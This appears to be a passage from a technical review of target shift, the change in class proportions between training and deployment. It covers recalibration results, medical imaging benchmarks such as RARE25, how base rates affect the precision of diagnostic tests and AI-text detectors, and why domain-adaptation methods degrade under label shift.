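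The gain from a correction is a risky measure of the damage from target shift. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the recalibrated network gained 24 points at α = 0.1, but it gained 21 points even when the proportions had hardly changed. Only about 3 of the 24 points clearly depend on the severity of the shift. Most of the rest must come from a strong bias in the original network.

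Alexandari and colleagues also tested a network that grades photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In the source data, 73% of the eyes were healthy. The full correction raised accuracy by 4.6 points when they changed this share to 50%, and by 3.7 points when they changed it to 90%. These gains are large for shifts of 23 and 17 points, though here too some of the gain may come from the recalibration.

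### Thirty medical image tasks

Godau and colleagues ran the broadest test of target shift in medicine. They collected 30 public classification tasks, each with two to eight classes and 1,200 to 121,583 images. The images included X-rays, MRI scans, microscope slides, photographs of the retina and pictures taken inside the body. For each task, they used half the data for training, 10% for validation and recalibration, and 10% for a balanced test set. The remaining 30% represented data from the hospital where the network would be used. From this 30%, they drew test sets in which the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as common as the rarest.

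Recalibration stopped calibration error from growing with this ratio. It also worked when Godau and colleagues deliberately gave it slightly wrong class proportions, which matters because a hospital would rarely know the exact ones.

On the 24 tasks with two classes, thresholds tuned on the balanced test set performed worse on the imbalanced data than the best possible thresholds, even for recalibrated networks. With two classes, recalibration changes the scores but keeps the patients in the same order. A new threshold tuned on balanced data therefore selects the same patients as without recalibration, which undoes the correction.

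Godau and colleagues also compared how each network performed on the balanced test set and on the imbalanced data. The table shows the largest differences for any task.

| Measure | Original network | Recalibrated network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.32 | 0.27 |

These differences, which can be rises or falls, measure how misleading the old test score was, not how much worse the decisions became. This is why accuracy changed more after recalibration, even though recalibration improved the decisions. For example, a recalibrated network for a two-class task that always predicts the more common class is right for 50% of the balanced test set and for 91% of cases (ten out of eleven) at a ratio of 10 to 1. The difference of 0.41 is the largest change in accuracy possible for a two-class task at this ratio.

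The accuracy change of 0.18 for an original network also fits the theory. The change in accuracy equals the total variation distance between the old and new class proportions times the difference between the class error rates. When two classes go from equally common to 10 to 1, this distance is 0.41, so a change of 0.18 requires error rates that differ by about 44 percentage points. That gap is large but plausible for the most extreme of 30 tasks.

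F1 can change a lot with class proportions, even when both error rates are moderate. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70% has an F1 of 0.76 on balanced data and 0.33 when there are ten negatives for every positive, although its result for each patient stays the same. This drop of 0.43 is close to the largest that Godau and colleagues found.

Alsulaimawi reports a similar fall on a dataset of yeast proteins. An ordinary network had an F1 of 0.35 when there were a quarter as many negatives per positive as in training, and 0.11 when there were four times as many. With the correction of Lipton and colleagues, F1 still fell from 0.56 to 0.42, because F1 depends on the class proportions.

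In the study by Godau and colleagues, recalibration reduced expected cost, which here is the error rate, by an average of 25%. This is the study's best evidence of harm to decisions. In the idealised example of two bell curves at −1 and +1, correcting a classifier trained on equal proportions would reduce the error by 59% at a ratio of 10 to 1, and by about 35% averaged over ratios from 1 to 10. The real networks gained somewhat less, but a similar amount.

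Godau and colleagues used the same training settings for every task and did not try to get the highest accuracy on each, so some of their networks were probably weaker than those a developer would deploy. The theory predicts that target shift does more harm when a classifier separates its classes poorly. The largest differences in the table may therefore overstate the effect on a well-tuned network.

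The figures come from the 2023 conference paper. The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), also uses 30 tasks and again finds that ignoring a change in prevalence can seriously harm calibration, thresholds and performance estimates. It adds that the new proportions can be estimated accurately from the data. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), the report on the RARE25 challenge, relies on the journal version to explain where prevalence matters most.

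### Long-tailed data

In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes are common and many are rare. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) trained networks on long-tailed data and tested them on balanced data, and did the reverse on two of the datasets. They then reweighted the networks' outputs using the true class proportions of the test set. The difference between the two error rates below is an estimate of the avoidable error, and is probably too low because a reweighted network is not the best possible classifier.

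| Dataset | Training data | Test data | Error, unchanged | Error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Long-tailed | Balanced | 68.3% | 65.9% |
| Places365 | Long-tailed | Balanced | 74.9% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | Long-tailed | Balanced | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Balanced | Long-tailed | 36.2% | 30.9% |
| Places365 | Balanced | Long-tailed | 41.8% | 11.9% |

The largest avoidable error was 30 points, on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Many of these scenes look alike, so a network that treats them all as equally common has many plausible answers for each photograph. Most of the scenes are rare in the test set, and a network that takes this into account can rule out most of the wrong answers.

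Someone who tracked only the accuracy of the unchanged Places365 network would not have learned that most of its mistakes were avoidable. The same was true of the bell-curve classifier trained on balanced data.

The networks trained on long-tailed data made many more errors, and reweighting lowered their error by only 2 to 8 points. In the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the most common class had about 450 training images and the rarest about four. A network can hardly learn what a class looks like from four images, and reweighting can't make up for the missing examples. Most of the high error on balanced data therefore probably comes from having too few examples, which would be a problem even if the class proportions never changed.

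Testing at several sets of class proportions can separate these effects better, if the results are reported for each set. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) uses seven sets. In three of them, the classes common in training are also common in testing, with ratios of 50, 25 and 10 between the most common class and the rarest. Another three reverse the order, and one is balanced.

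The paper also reports accuracy on images distorted in 15 ways, averaged over the seven sets for each distortion. An unadapted CIFAR-10 network got 20% of images right with one kind of noise and 70% with changed brightness. Since both figures average over the same proportions, the 50-point difference must come from the distortions. Image quality therefore matters a great deal on this benchmark, but these averages do not show the effect of the class proportions.

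### Test sets with naturally different proportions

Target shift is likely in plant identification because a species looks much the same wherever it grows, but which species are common depends on the location and the time of year. Sipka and colleagues took a network that recognises 10,000 plant species and tested it on 2,072 photographs from a plant recognition competition held the following year. Correcting for the new proportions raised its accuracy from 38.0% to 41.4%, or by about 70 photographs. They had to estimate the proportions from the test photographs, with only about one photograph for every five species. Because the estimate was so rough, the gain is probably smaller than it would have been with the true proportions.

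Biologists often have other information about which species to expect. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that lowers a species' score if the training data contain few records of it within 250 kilometres of the site, or if it usually grows at a different altitude. A species with at least 40 nearby records gets no location penalty. These penalties are a hand-designed substitute for importance weights, which can't be calculated because the true local proportions are unknown.

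Sipka and colleagues also trained a network on WebVision, a long-tailed and partly mislabelled set of images from the web, and tested it on ImageNet, whose classes are equally common. Correcting for the change in class proportions raised accuracy from 57.1% to 58.2%.

Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to assign computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv to 23 categories, using the words in each abstract. The papers dated from 1991 to 2020, and they tested the classifier on the most recent quarter. The category proportions had changed by then because research interests had changed. The unchanged classifier's error was 27.2%, and the best fixed reweighting, chosen with hindsight, reduced it to 25.6%.

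The gains in these natural cases are between 1 and 3.4 points, much smaller than the 30 points on Places365. One reason may be that the natural shifts were milder. Another is that the contents of a class can change too. For example, a machine learning abstract from 2019 contains words that hardly anyone used in 2010, and reweighting the classes can't fix the mistakes this causes.

All of these classifiers chose from a fixed list of classes and learned the class proportions during training. Target shift could also arise when a language model classifies text using a few labelled examples in its prompt, because the class proportions in those examples may differ from those in the text it classifies. Results from ordinary classifiers do not reliably predict the size of that effect.

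### Medical tests at other hospitals

A change in prevalence does not always harm calibration. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* (2026) tests a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in six groups of recordings. In one group, 2.0% of recordings showed the condition and the average predicted probability was 2.1%. In another, the figures were 9.8% and 9.7%. The network needed no recalibration for either group, although its training data can't have matched the prevalence of both.

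This is consistent with the theory if the network separates the two classes very well, because most of its scores are then close to 0 or 1, and multiplying the odds by about five barely changes such scores. In five of the six groups, the network's F1 also stayed almost the same across a wide range of thresholds around 0.5, which suggests that few recordings had intermediate scores.

In the sixth group, the condition occurred in 8.9% of recordings, about the same share as in the second group, but the average predicted probability was 19.7%. Prevalence can't explain why the network was well calibrated on the second group and so badly calibrated on the sixth. The recordings in the sixth group were different because they came from analogue tapes made between 1975 and 1979.

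*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) reaches a similar result with heart sound classifiers, which it tests on two outside datasets, one with 20.5% abnormal recordings and one with 80%. One of its measures is average precision, the precision averaged over all levels of sensitivity. A random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of abnormal recordings, so scores from the two datasets are not directly comparable. The best score on the first dataset was 0.41, about twice the random level. Two networks scored 0.69 and 0.78 on the second, both below the random level of 0.80.

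On the first dataset, choosing a new threshold changed the results very little. If the problem had been target shift and a misplaced threshold, a new threshold would have helped more. On the second dataset, the two failing networks were no better than chance at ranking abnormal recordings above normal ones. Target shift alone can't cause this in a network that ranked them well on the source data, because it leaves the area under the ROC curve unchanged. The heart sounds, or the way the hospitals recorded them, must have differed too.

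## False alarms when the positive class becomes rare

When a clinic flags a patient, the doctor wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill. The answer is the classifier's precision. Let π be the share of positives in the population, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, which is the share of negatives that the classifier flags. True alarms then make up πs of all cases and false alarms make up (1 − π)f, so

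precision = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

The ratio of true to false alarms is simpler:

true alarms / false alarms = (s/f) × π/(1 − π)

Target shift doesn't change s or f, so only the last factor changes. When positives are rare, that factor is approximately π, so if positives become ten times rarer, there are about ten times as many false alarms for each true one.

*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* uses a well-known breast cancer screening problem that even physicians often get wrong. In it, 1% of women have cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A positive result is therefore about eight times as likely for a woman with cancer. But there are 99 women without cancer for each woman who has it, so only 7.8% of positive results are correct.

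Finding every cancer would raise the mammogram's precision only to 9.5%, while halving its false positive rate would raise it to 14.4%. When 1% of cases are positive, a test that flags 1% of negatives cannot have a precision much above 50%, however sensitive it is.

The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, rises as a condition becomes rarer. *MMSE in primary care practice*, a paper on a short test for cognitive impairment, attributes lower positive and negative predictive values in primary care to the lower base rate there. The base rate can explain only the lower positive predictive value. If the negative predictive value also fell, the test itself must have worked less well on those patients.

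Clinical psychologists described the problem early. In *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), Rosen used suicide to show the limits of predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen applied the point to psychological tests in general in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). They argued that an efficient test must allow more correct decisions than the base rates alone, and complained that publications "virtually never" reported base rates. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, their colleagues also tended to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its precision.

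When a condition is rare, the best guess from base rates alone is always "negative". A test adds true alarms in a share πs of all cases and false alarms in a share (1 − π)f. It therefore makes more correct decisions than always answering "negative" only if true alarms outnumber false ones, so its precision must be above 50%. The mammogram's precision is far below that, but counting correct decisions treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm.

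### Early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus

In Barrett's oesophagus, long-term acid reflux has changed the lining of the lower gullet, which raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies so that doctors can find early cancers and their precursors, but well under 1% of patients develop cancer in a given year. In the RARE25 challenge of 2025, teams built classifiers to spot these lesions in endoscopic images. The organisers published the results in April 2026 in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*.

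Eleven teams submitted final systems. The organisers had given them 3,095 training images, of which 158 showed lesions. The test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with lesions, so 12% were positive. The organisers also made 1,000 resampled test sets, each with all the normal images but only one lesion image for every 100 normal ones, the ratio they expect in practice. They ranked the teams by precision at the threshold where a system finds 90% of the lesions.

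The best system, from a team at the German Cancer Research Center, had a precision of 0.320 on the full test set and a median precision of 0.035 on the resampled ones. No team reached 0.04 on the resampled sets.

Bayes' rule predicts almost exactly this drop. At 90% sensitivity, the best system flagged about 2,909 lesion images in the full test set. Since 32% of its alarms were correct, it must also have flagged about 6,180 (27%) of the normal images. With these two rates, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 3.3% on the resampled sets.

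| | Full test set | Resampled test set |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 23,176 | 23,176 |
| Lesion images | 3,232 | about 232 |
| Lesion images flagged | 2,909 | 209 |
| Normal images flagged | 6,180 | 6,180 |
| Precision implied by these counts | 32% | 3.3% |
| Precision reported | 32% | 3.5% (median) |

The difference between 3.3% and 3.5% may come from the resampling, because 232 lesion images determine the 90% threshold less exactly than 3,232 do. Only the resampled versions of the test set reflect the low prevalence of routine surveillance, although the organisers state that the whole test set does. The precision measured on the full test set would overestimate precision in the clinic about ninefold.

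On the full test set, the best system had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, the same as for the two bell curves centred on −1 and +1. At 90% sensitivity, the bell-curve classifier flags 24% of negatives, and its precision is 3.7% when there is one positive for every 100 negatives. A precision below 4% is therefore roughly what to expect from a system with an area of 0.92.

The winning team followed Godau and colleagues in recalibrating its outputs for the expected ratio of 1 to 100. This could not have improved the team's score, because recalibration does not change the ranking of the images.

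Target shift also cannot change which system has the highest precision at 90% sensitivity, because that is the one with the lowest false positive rate whatever the class proportions. The German team came first on both versions of the test, but in only 60% of the resamples, because chance affects the ranking when there are so few lesion images. The ranking by precision averaged over all levels of sensitivity is less stable. The German team led on the full test set with 0.82, but a team from the University of Tokyo had the highest median on the resampled sets, at 0.53.

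Other systems were much less precise. The organisers report that the best precision on the full test set was 52% higher than the fifth best, which was 50% higher than the tenth. Based on those ratios, the fifth system's precision was about 21% and the tenth's about 14%, while flagging images at random would give 12%. To find 90% of the lesions, the tenth system had to flag roughly three quarters of the normal images.

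Target shift explains less of the gap between the final results and the teams' own tests. In cross-validation on the training images, 5% of which were positive, a South Korean team measured a mean precision of 0.25 at 90% sensitivity. This implies a false positive rate of about 14%, which would give a precision of 5.8% at a class ratio of 1 to 100. The team's final median precision was no higher than the winner's 3.5%. Either something besides the class proportions made its system worse, or its own estimate was too optimistic. Both are plausible, since the training images came from two hospitals and the validation and test images from twelve, and each round of cross-validation had only about 32 lesion images.

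### Detectors of machine-written text

The same arithmetic applies to detectors of machine-written text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If half of all essays are machine-written, 95% of the essays it flags are machine-written. If 1% are machine-written, then out of 10,000 essays it flags about 95 machine-written ones and 495 human ones, so its precision is 16%.

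Schnell also warns that a score such as "98% AI-generated" may not be a probability. Even if it is, it may need correcting for target shift. If a detector is calibrated on equal numbers of human and machine-written essays, a score of 98% corresponds to a 33% chance that an essay is machine-written when only 1% of the essays being checked are.

AI-generated text on the web is a real example of positives becoming more common. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimate that the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. Their main detector, an open model from Pangram, detected 72% of the machine-written English texts in a benchmark. They had set its threshold to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts, but it flagged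 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022, when humans wrote almost all text.

The table applies the precision formula to these rates. It is only a rough guide to the detector's real precision, because the sensitivity comes from a benchmark and the 24% covers pages in all languages.

| Share of pages that are machine-written | Precision if f = 1% | Precision if f = 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 14% |
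| 5% | 79% | 46% |
| 24% | 96% | 83% |

Within each column, target shift makes the same detector more trustworthy as machine-written text becomes more common. The columns differ from each other for a separate reason, which is that human-written web pages are different from the human-written texts in the benchmark. The resulting higher false positive rate matters much more when positives are rare, cutting precision by two thirds when 1% of pages are machine-written but by only about an eighth at 24%.

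False positive rates can vary widely between groups of human texts. The open Pangram model flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language. These false alarms clustered on particular websites, so Visokay and colleagues suspect that page templates triggered them. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers.

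Some detectors now have false positive rates low enough to avoid the collapse in precision. Visokay and colleagues also tried Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. Their figures for the benchmark of English texts imply a sensitivity of about 87%. With these rates, precision would be about 99% when 1% of pages are machine-written, and about 90% when 0.1% are. Two false alarms are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely, but even if it were three times as high, precision would still be about 97% when 1% of pages are machine-written.

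### Raising the threshold

A developer can usually increase precision by raising the decision threshold, but the classifier then misses more positives. The increase in missed positives can be large, as it is for the bell-curve classifier when there is one positive for every 100 negatives.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 18% | 0.18% | 50% |

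For half of its alarms to be correct, this classifier has to miss more than four in five positives.

The best RARE25 systems did better than this at high thresholds. The Tokyo team's precision, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, had a median of 0.53 on the resampled test sets. Since its precision at 90% sensitivity was below 4%, it must have been well above 50% at some lower levels. However, in the examples that the organisers show, every system found the advanced lesions and most struggled with very subtle ones, so a higher threshold would tend to miss the early lesions that surveillance is meant to find.

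Evaluations of text detectors now commonly fix the false positive rate and report the sensitivity at that rate. *AEyeDE* (2026) fixes it at 1%, on the grounds that falsely accusing someone of using AI is unacceptable. Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, also states a rate below 1% for whole documents, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). Whether 1% is low enough depends on the class proportions. If 1% of students hand in machine-written essays, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would make about one false accusation for every correct one, even if it caught every machine-written essay.

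A detector's threshold alone is a poor guide to its false positive rate. At a threshold of 0.95, one of the eight detectors in *Who Writes What* (2025) flagged none of the human texts and another flagged 75% of them. Small changes in what counts as a positive can matter as much. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for the detector GPTZero when only its "AI" label counts, but the rate rises by an order of magnitude when "mixed" essays and low-confidence answers count too. If machine-written essays are rare, this means up to ten times as many false alarms per correct detection.

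### Following up with a second test

When only people who test positive take a second test, the condition is more common among them than in the population. Among women with a positive mammogram in the earlier example, 7.8% have cancer instead of 1%. If these women took a second test with the same error rates, 41% of those who tested positive again would have cancer, provided the two tests' errors are independent among women with cancer and among those without. Requiring two positive results would lower sensitivity, though, because only 64% of the women with cancer would test positive twice.

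Independence is hard to come by if both tests look at the same evidence, but Visokay and colleagues found a pair of detectors that come close on human text. The open Pangram model learned from labelled examples, whereas the other detector, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. On 1.77 million pages from before 2022, they both flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 one would expect from independent errors. That is a joint false positive rate of 0.3%, while the Pangram model alone flagged between 9% and 13% of such pages, depending on how central the website was. (These rates exceed 4.5% because the pages apparently include partly English ones.)

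Each detector found just over 72% of the machine-written texts in the benchmark. Their misses overlapped somewhat, and the published correlation implies that both would flag about 58% of the texts. If 1% of pages were machine-written, counting only pages that both detectors flag would therefore raise precision from about 6% to about 66%. A second detector from the same developer may add less information. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine-written texts that the open Pangram model missed, but only 4% of those that the open model found.

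In endoscopy, the second test would be the doctor's review of the images the system flags. But people miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A doctor's sensitivity, unlike a fixed classifier's, may therefore change with the class proportions. Lesions would still be rare in the images the doctor reviews, appearing in only 3% of them.

Vanderplas and Vanderplas, in *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, argue that excessive false alarms are a problem only for predictions based on a single sign. In their example, an event affects 100 people in 100,000, and a rule combining three signs finds 70% of cases with no false alarms. Combining signs can help, but the precision formula also applies to the combined rule. At that base rate and sensitivity, a false positive rate of 0.07% would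 make half of the alarms wrong. To show with 95% confidence that a rule's false positive rate is below 0.07%, researchers would have to test it on more than 4,000 negative cases and get no false alarms.

### When low precision is acceptable

Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argues that predictive values need not always be high. Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm may only require a few seconds to look at an image again, or it may lead to an accusation that can damage a student's career.

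In the resampled RARE25 sets, the best system raised about 30 false alarms for each lesion it found. Using the system is better than flagging nothing if missing a lesion is more than 30 times as bad as a false alarm. About one in 730 of the images it does not flag shows a lesion, compared with one in 101 overall.

This alone does not justify such a low threshold. Images just above the threshold are less likely to show a lesion than the average flagged image, so it may be better not to flag them. In the bell-curve example, an input at the threshold for 90% sensitivity has a 0.57% chance of being positive, which is lower than the share of positives in the whole population. Flagging it makes sense only if a miss is at least about 176 times as bad as a false alarm.

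Each false alarm may also do more harm as the number of alarms grows, because doctors who learn to ignore the system no longer benefit from its correct alarms. The RARE25 organisers warn that frequent false alarms could erode doctors' trust, tire them and prolong the procedure, which could cancel out the gain in sensitivity.

### Anomaly detection

The organisers suggest anomaly detection, which none of the eleven teams tried. An anomaly detector learns what normal tissue looks like, mostly or entirely from normal images, and flags whatever deviates from it. Benchmarks for finding defects in factory products often work this way. The approach would make better use of the RARE25 training data, which has 2,937 normal images and only 158 of lesions, and it might detect kinds of lesion that are missing from the training set. But healthy tissue varies far more than factory products do, so the detector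 could flag harmless variation as disease.

The organisers call these methods "prevalence-agnostic". The term is accurate for training, because a system that sees only normal images cannot learn how common lesions are. Its precision in the clinic would still depend on how common they are, as any other system's would. With one lesion image per 100 normal ones, an anomaly detector with 90% sensitivity would need a false positive rate of 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct. The best team's rate was 27%, about 30 times as high.

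## Why some adaptation methods do worse under target shift

Under target shift, an unchanged classifier keeps the same error rate on each class. Many adaptation methods retrain or adjust the classifier with unlabelled target data, so this is no longer guaranteed. Researchers designed most of these methods for changes in how the inputs look, such as from computer-generated images to photographs, and tested them on benchmarks where the class proportions hardly change. When the proportions do change, the adapted classifier can be worse than the original.

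### Domain-adversarial training

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that many others have built on. Its network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, called features. A label predictor learns to predict the class from the features of labeled source examples. A domain classifier learns to predict from the features whether an example came from the source or the target, which requires no class labels from the target.

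The feature extractor learns features that help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier. A layer between the extractor and the domain classifier passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the training signal that comes back by a negative number, so the extractor changes in the direction that increases the domain classifier's errors.

Adversarial training is meant to give source and target features the same distribution, so that the label predictor works equally well on both. Ganin and colleagues based this on a theorem that says the target error is at most the sum of three main terms, plus an allowance for limited data. The terms are the source error, a distance between the source and target features, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier could have on source and target. Adversarial training reduces the first two. Nobody can measure the third without target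 labels, and aligning the features can increase it.

Under target shift, even ideal features are distributed differently in the source and the target. Suppose half of the source and 10% of the target are positive, and the features separate the two classes perfectly. A domain classifier that sees equal numbers of source and target examples can label every positive "source" and every negative "target" and be right 70% of the time. Adversarial training penalises the feature extractor for making this possible. To bring the domain classifier down to 50%, the extractor has to make some of the target's negatives look like positives.

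Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on the source, where half of the examples are positive. It therefore labels half of the source examples "positive". If adaptation gives the features the same distribution in the target, the classifier labels half of the target examples "positive" too. Only 10% of the target examples are positive, so at least 40% of its target labels are wrong. Without adaptation, a classifier with no source errors would have made no mistakes on the target either.

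### The lower bound

The same counting argument applies to a classifier that makes some mistakes on the source, and to any number of classes. The share of examples that a classifier assigns to a class can differ from that class's true share only if the classifier makes mistakes. If the source and target feature distributions are identical, the source and target error rates must therefore add up to at least d, the total variation distance between the source and target class proportions.

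Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound for two classes that also covers imperfect alignment. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended it to any number of classes in their Theorem 2.1:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (√J(classes) − √J(features))²

J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between source and target, which measures how far two distributions are from their average and is zero if they are identical. The theorem requires J to be at least as large for the class proportions as for the features. The label predictor must also receive the inputs only through the features, and source and target must share the same extractor and predictor. The theorem does not assume that the class-conditional distributions stay fixed. Because it concerns whole populations, collecting more data does not help.

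The bound is loose. In the example above, J for the class proportions is 0.15 (using base-2 logarithms), so the theorem guarantees only that the combined error is at least 7%, compared with 40% from counting. The bound is mainly useful for showing that the minimum combined error rises as the features become better aligned. Tachet des Combes and colleagues conclude that algorithms which align features and minimise the source error are "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ. That is true if the goal is perfect alignment, but real training never reaches it, and partial alignment may still correct enough of a change in appearance to outweigh the harm.

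When the class proportions are equal, the bound is zero, but alignment can still fail. Zhao and colleagues give an example with source inputs spread evenly between −1 and 0 and target inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. An input is positive if it lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so half of each population is positive. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the alignment is perfect. But the source positives now lie above 0.5 and the target positives below it. Any prediction for a given feature value is therefore wrong in one of the two populations, so a classifier's source and target error rates add up to 100%.

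### Reweighting the alignment

Tachet des Combes and colleagues fixed the method by weighting each source example by its class's importance weight when training the domain classifier. In the example with 10% positives, source positives get a weight of 0.2 and source negatives get 1.8. The weighted source then also has 10% positives, so good features no longer reveal where an example came from. The true weights are unknown in practice, so the method estimates them during training from the label classifier's predictions.

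They tested this on standard image collections, including handwritten digits from two sources, computer-generated images and photographs (Visda), and pictures of everyday objects in several styles (Office-Home). These collections have fairly balanced classes, so to increase the shift they kept only 30% of the source images from half of the classes. The table gives accuracy on the target in percent.

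| | Digits | Digits, subsampled | Visda | Visda, subsampled | Office-Home, subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.2 | 75.7 | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial training | 93.2 | 83.2 | 61.9 | 52.9 | 51.8 |
| Reweighted, estimated weights | 94.9 | 92.5 | 63.5 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
| Reweighted, true weights | 95.3 | 94.5 | 64.2 | 62.1 | 60.9 |

With the wider shift, the advantage of adversarial training over no adaptation fell from 16 to 8 points on the digits and from 13 to 4 points on Visda. On subsampled Office-Home it was only half a point. Reweighting restored most of the advantage.

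The method also weights the label predictor's training so that every class counts equally, but this contributed little. Alone, it raised accuracy on the subsampled digits from 83.2% to 84.5%, whereas weighting only the domain classifier's training raised it to 94.4%. This is good evidence that the harm came from the alignment, not just from having fewer examples of some classes. In 100 further tasks with random subsets of the digit classes, the reweighted method beat the ordinary one every time, and by more when the class proportions differed more.

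The table shows the best accuracy each method reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels. This favors ordinary adversarial training in particular, because its accuracy on the subsampled digits began to fall after a few passes through the data. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that it was merging classes that are more common in the target with classes that are less common there, which is consistent with the counting argument.

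The reweighted method is also partly circular. Its training aims to match the features within each class between source and target, but the weight estimates have a guarantee only if those features already match. Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* and report that the estimates break down once the mismatch is large enough.

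### A larger benchmark

In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested whether other adaptation methods have the same weakness. They compared 13 methods on 14 datasets of images, text and tables, training more than 30,000 models. In each dataset, the source and target already differed somewhat within the classes, for example because the images came from different hospitals. The researchers then drew new class proportions for the target from a Dirichlet distribution at several levels of severity, which gave 560 source-target pairs.

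When the class proportions changed little or not at all, adaptation often did better than a classifier trained only on the source data. Under the most severe shift, nearly all the methods did worse than that classifier, so the problem is not specific to adversarial training. The exception was Noisy Student, which trains a network on the predictions of an earlier one.

Garg and colleagues combined two known corrections that work with almost any adaptation method. The first balances the training data before each pass by sampling equal numbers of source examples from each class and equal numbers of target examples from each predicted class. If the predictions are right, the source and target samples then have the same class proportions. The second estimates the real target proportions after training and reweights the classifier's outputs to match. Together they often raised accuracy by 2 to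 10 points under large shifts, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same.

No method was best in every case. For text, the best overall choice was the source-only classifier with reweighted outputs, so the adaptation itself did not improve overall results.

The reweighted adversarial method of Tachet des Combes and colleagues did worse in this benchmark than in their own tests. It improved on ordinary adversarial training, but under severe shift it often fell below the source-only classifier. One likely reason is that Garg and colleagues decided when to stop training by accuracy on source data, as a developer without target labels would have to. Choosing the stopping point with target labels instead changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 points on tables. Garg and colleagues also trained stronger source-only classifiers than those in earlier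 publications, partly by using randomly altered copies of the images.

### Classes that occur on only one side

The errors implied by the counting argument are worst when some source classes are missing from the target. Suppose the source has ten equally common classes and only four of them occur in the target. A classifier with no source errors and perfectly aligned features would assign 60% of the target examples to the six missing classes.

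Reweighting can handle this case in principle, because the missing classes get a weight of zero. However, *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (Ren, Guo and Yan, 2026) argues that learning good weights generally requires the inputs within the shared classes to differ very little between source and target. Other methods treat any example beyond a set distance from the shared classes as belonging to a class found only in the source or only in the target. These methods fail if examples of a shared class differ more from each other than from examples of such a class. For instance, a photograph and a sketch of the same object may have less in common than photographs of two different objects.

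Ren and colleagues therefore compare examples only within small neighbourhoods of the feature space, where they expect members of the same class to be closest together. They use optimal transport, a technique that finds the closest overall match between two sets of points, and treat examples that are hard to match as belonging to unshared classes. In their experiments, this generally did better than earlier methods. Their method also covers new classes in the target, a case that the definition of target shift excludes.

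### Recomputing batch statistics

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network during use, without access to the source data. One of the simplest forms relies on batch normalisation, which many image networks use. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each feature and divides the result by a standard deviation. Normally the network uses the means and standard deviations stored during training, but the adapted network recalculates them from the incoming images. If a new camera makes every image darker, recalculating them can remove the difference.

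Under target shift, a feature's mean changes because the class proportions change. In the earlier example of two bell curves centred on −1 and +1, a classifier trained on balanced data has a training mean and a cut-off of 0. If only 10% of the target examples are positive, the target mean is −0.8. Subtracting this mean from the target data moves the cut-off to −0.8 on the original scale, although the best cut-off is now +1.1. The error rises from 15.9% to 38%, while the best cut-off would give 7%.

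The recalculation pushes the classifier's share of positive predictions back towards its training level, much as adversarial training does. In the example, the share is 48%, compared with 50% in training. A batch of only negatives would be worse, because the cut-off would move to the middle of their bell curve and the classifier would get half of them wrong.

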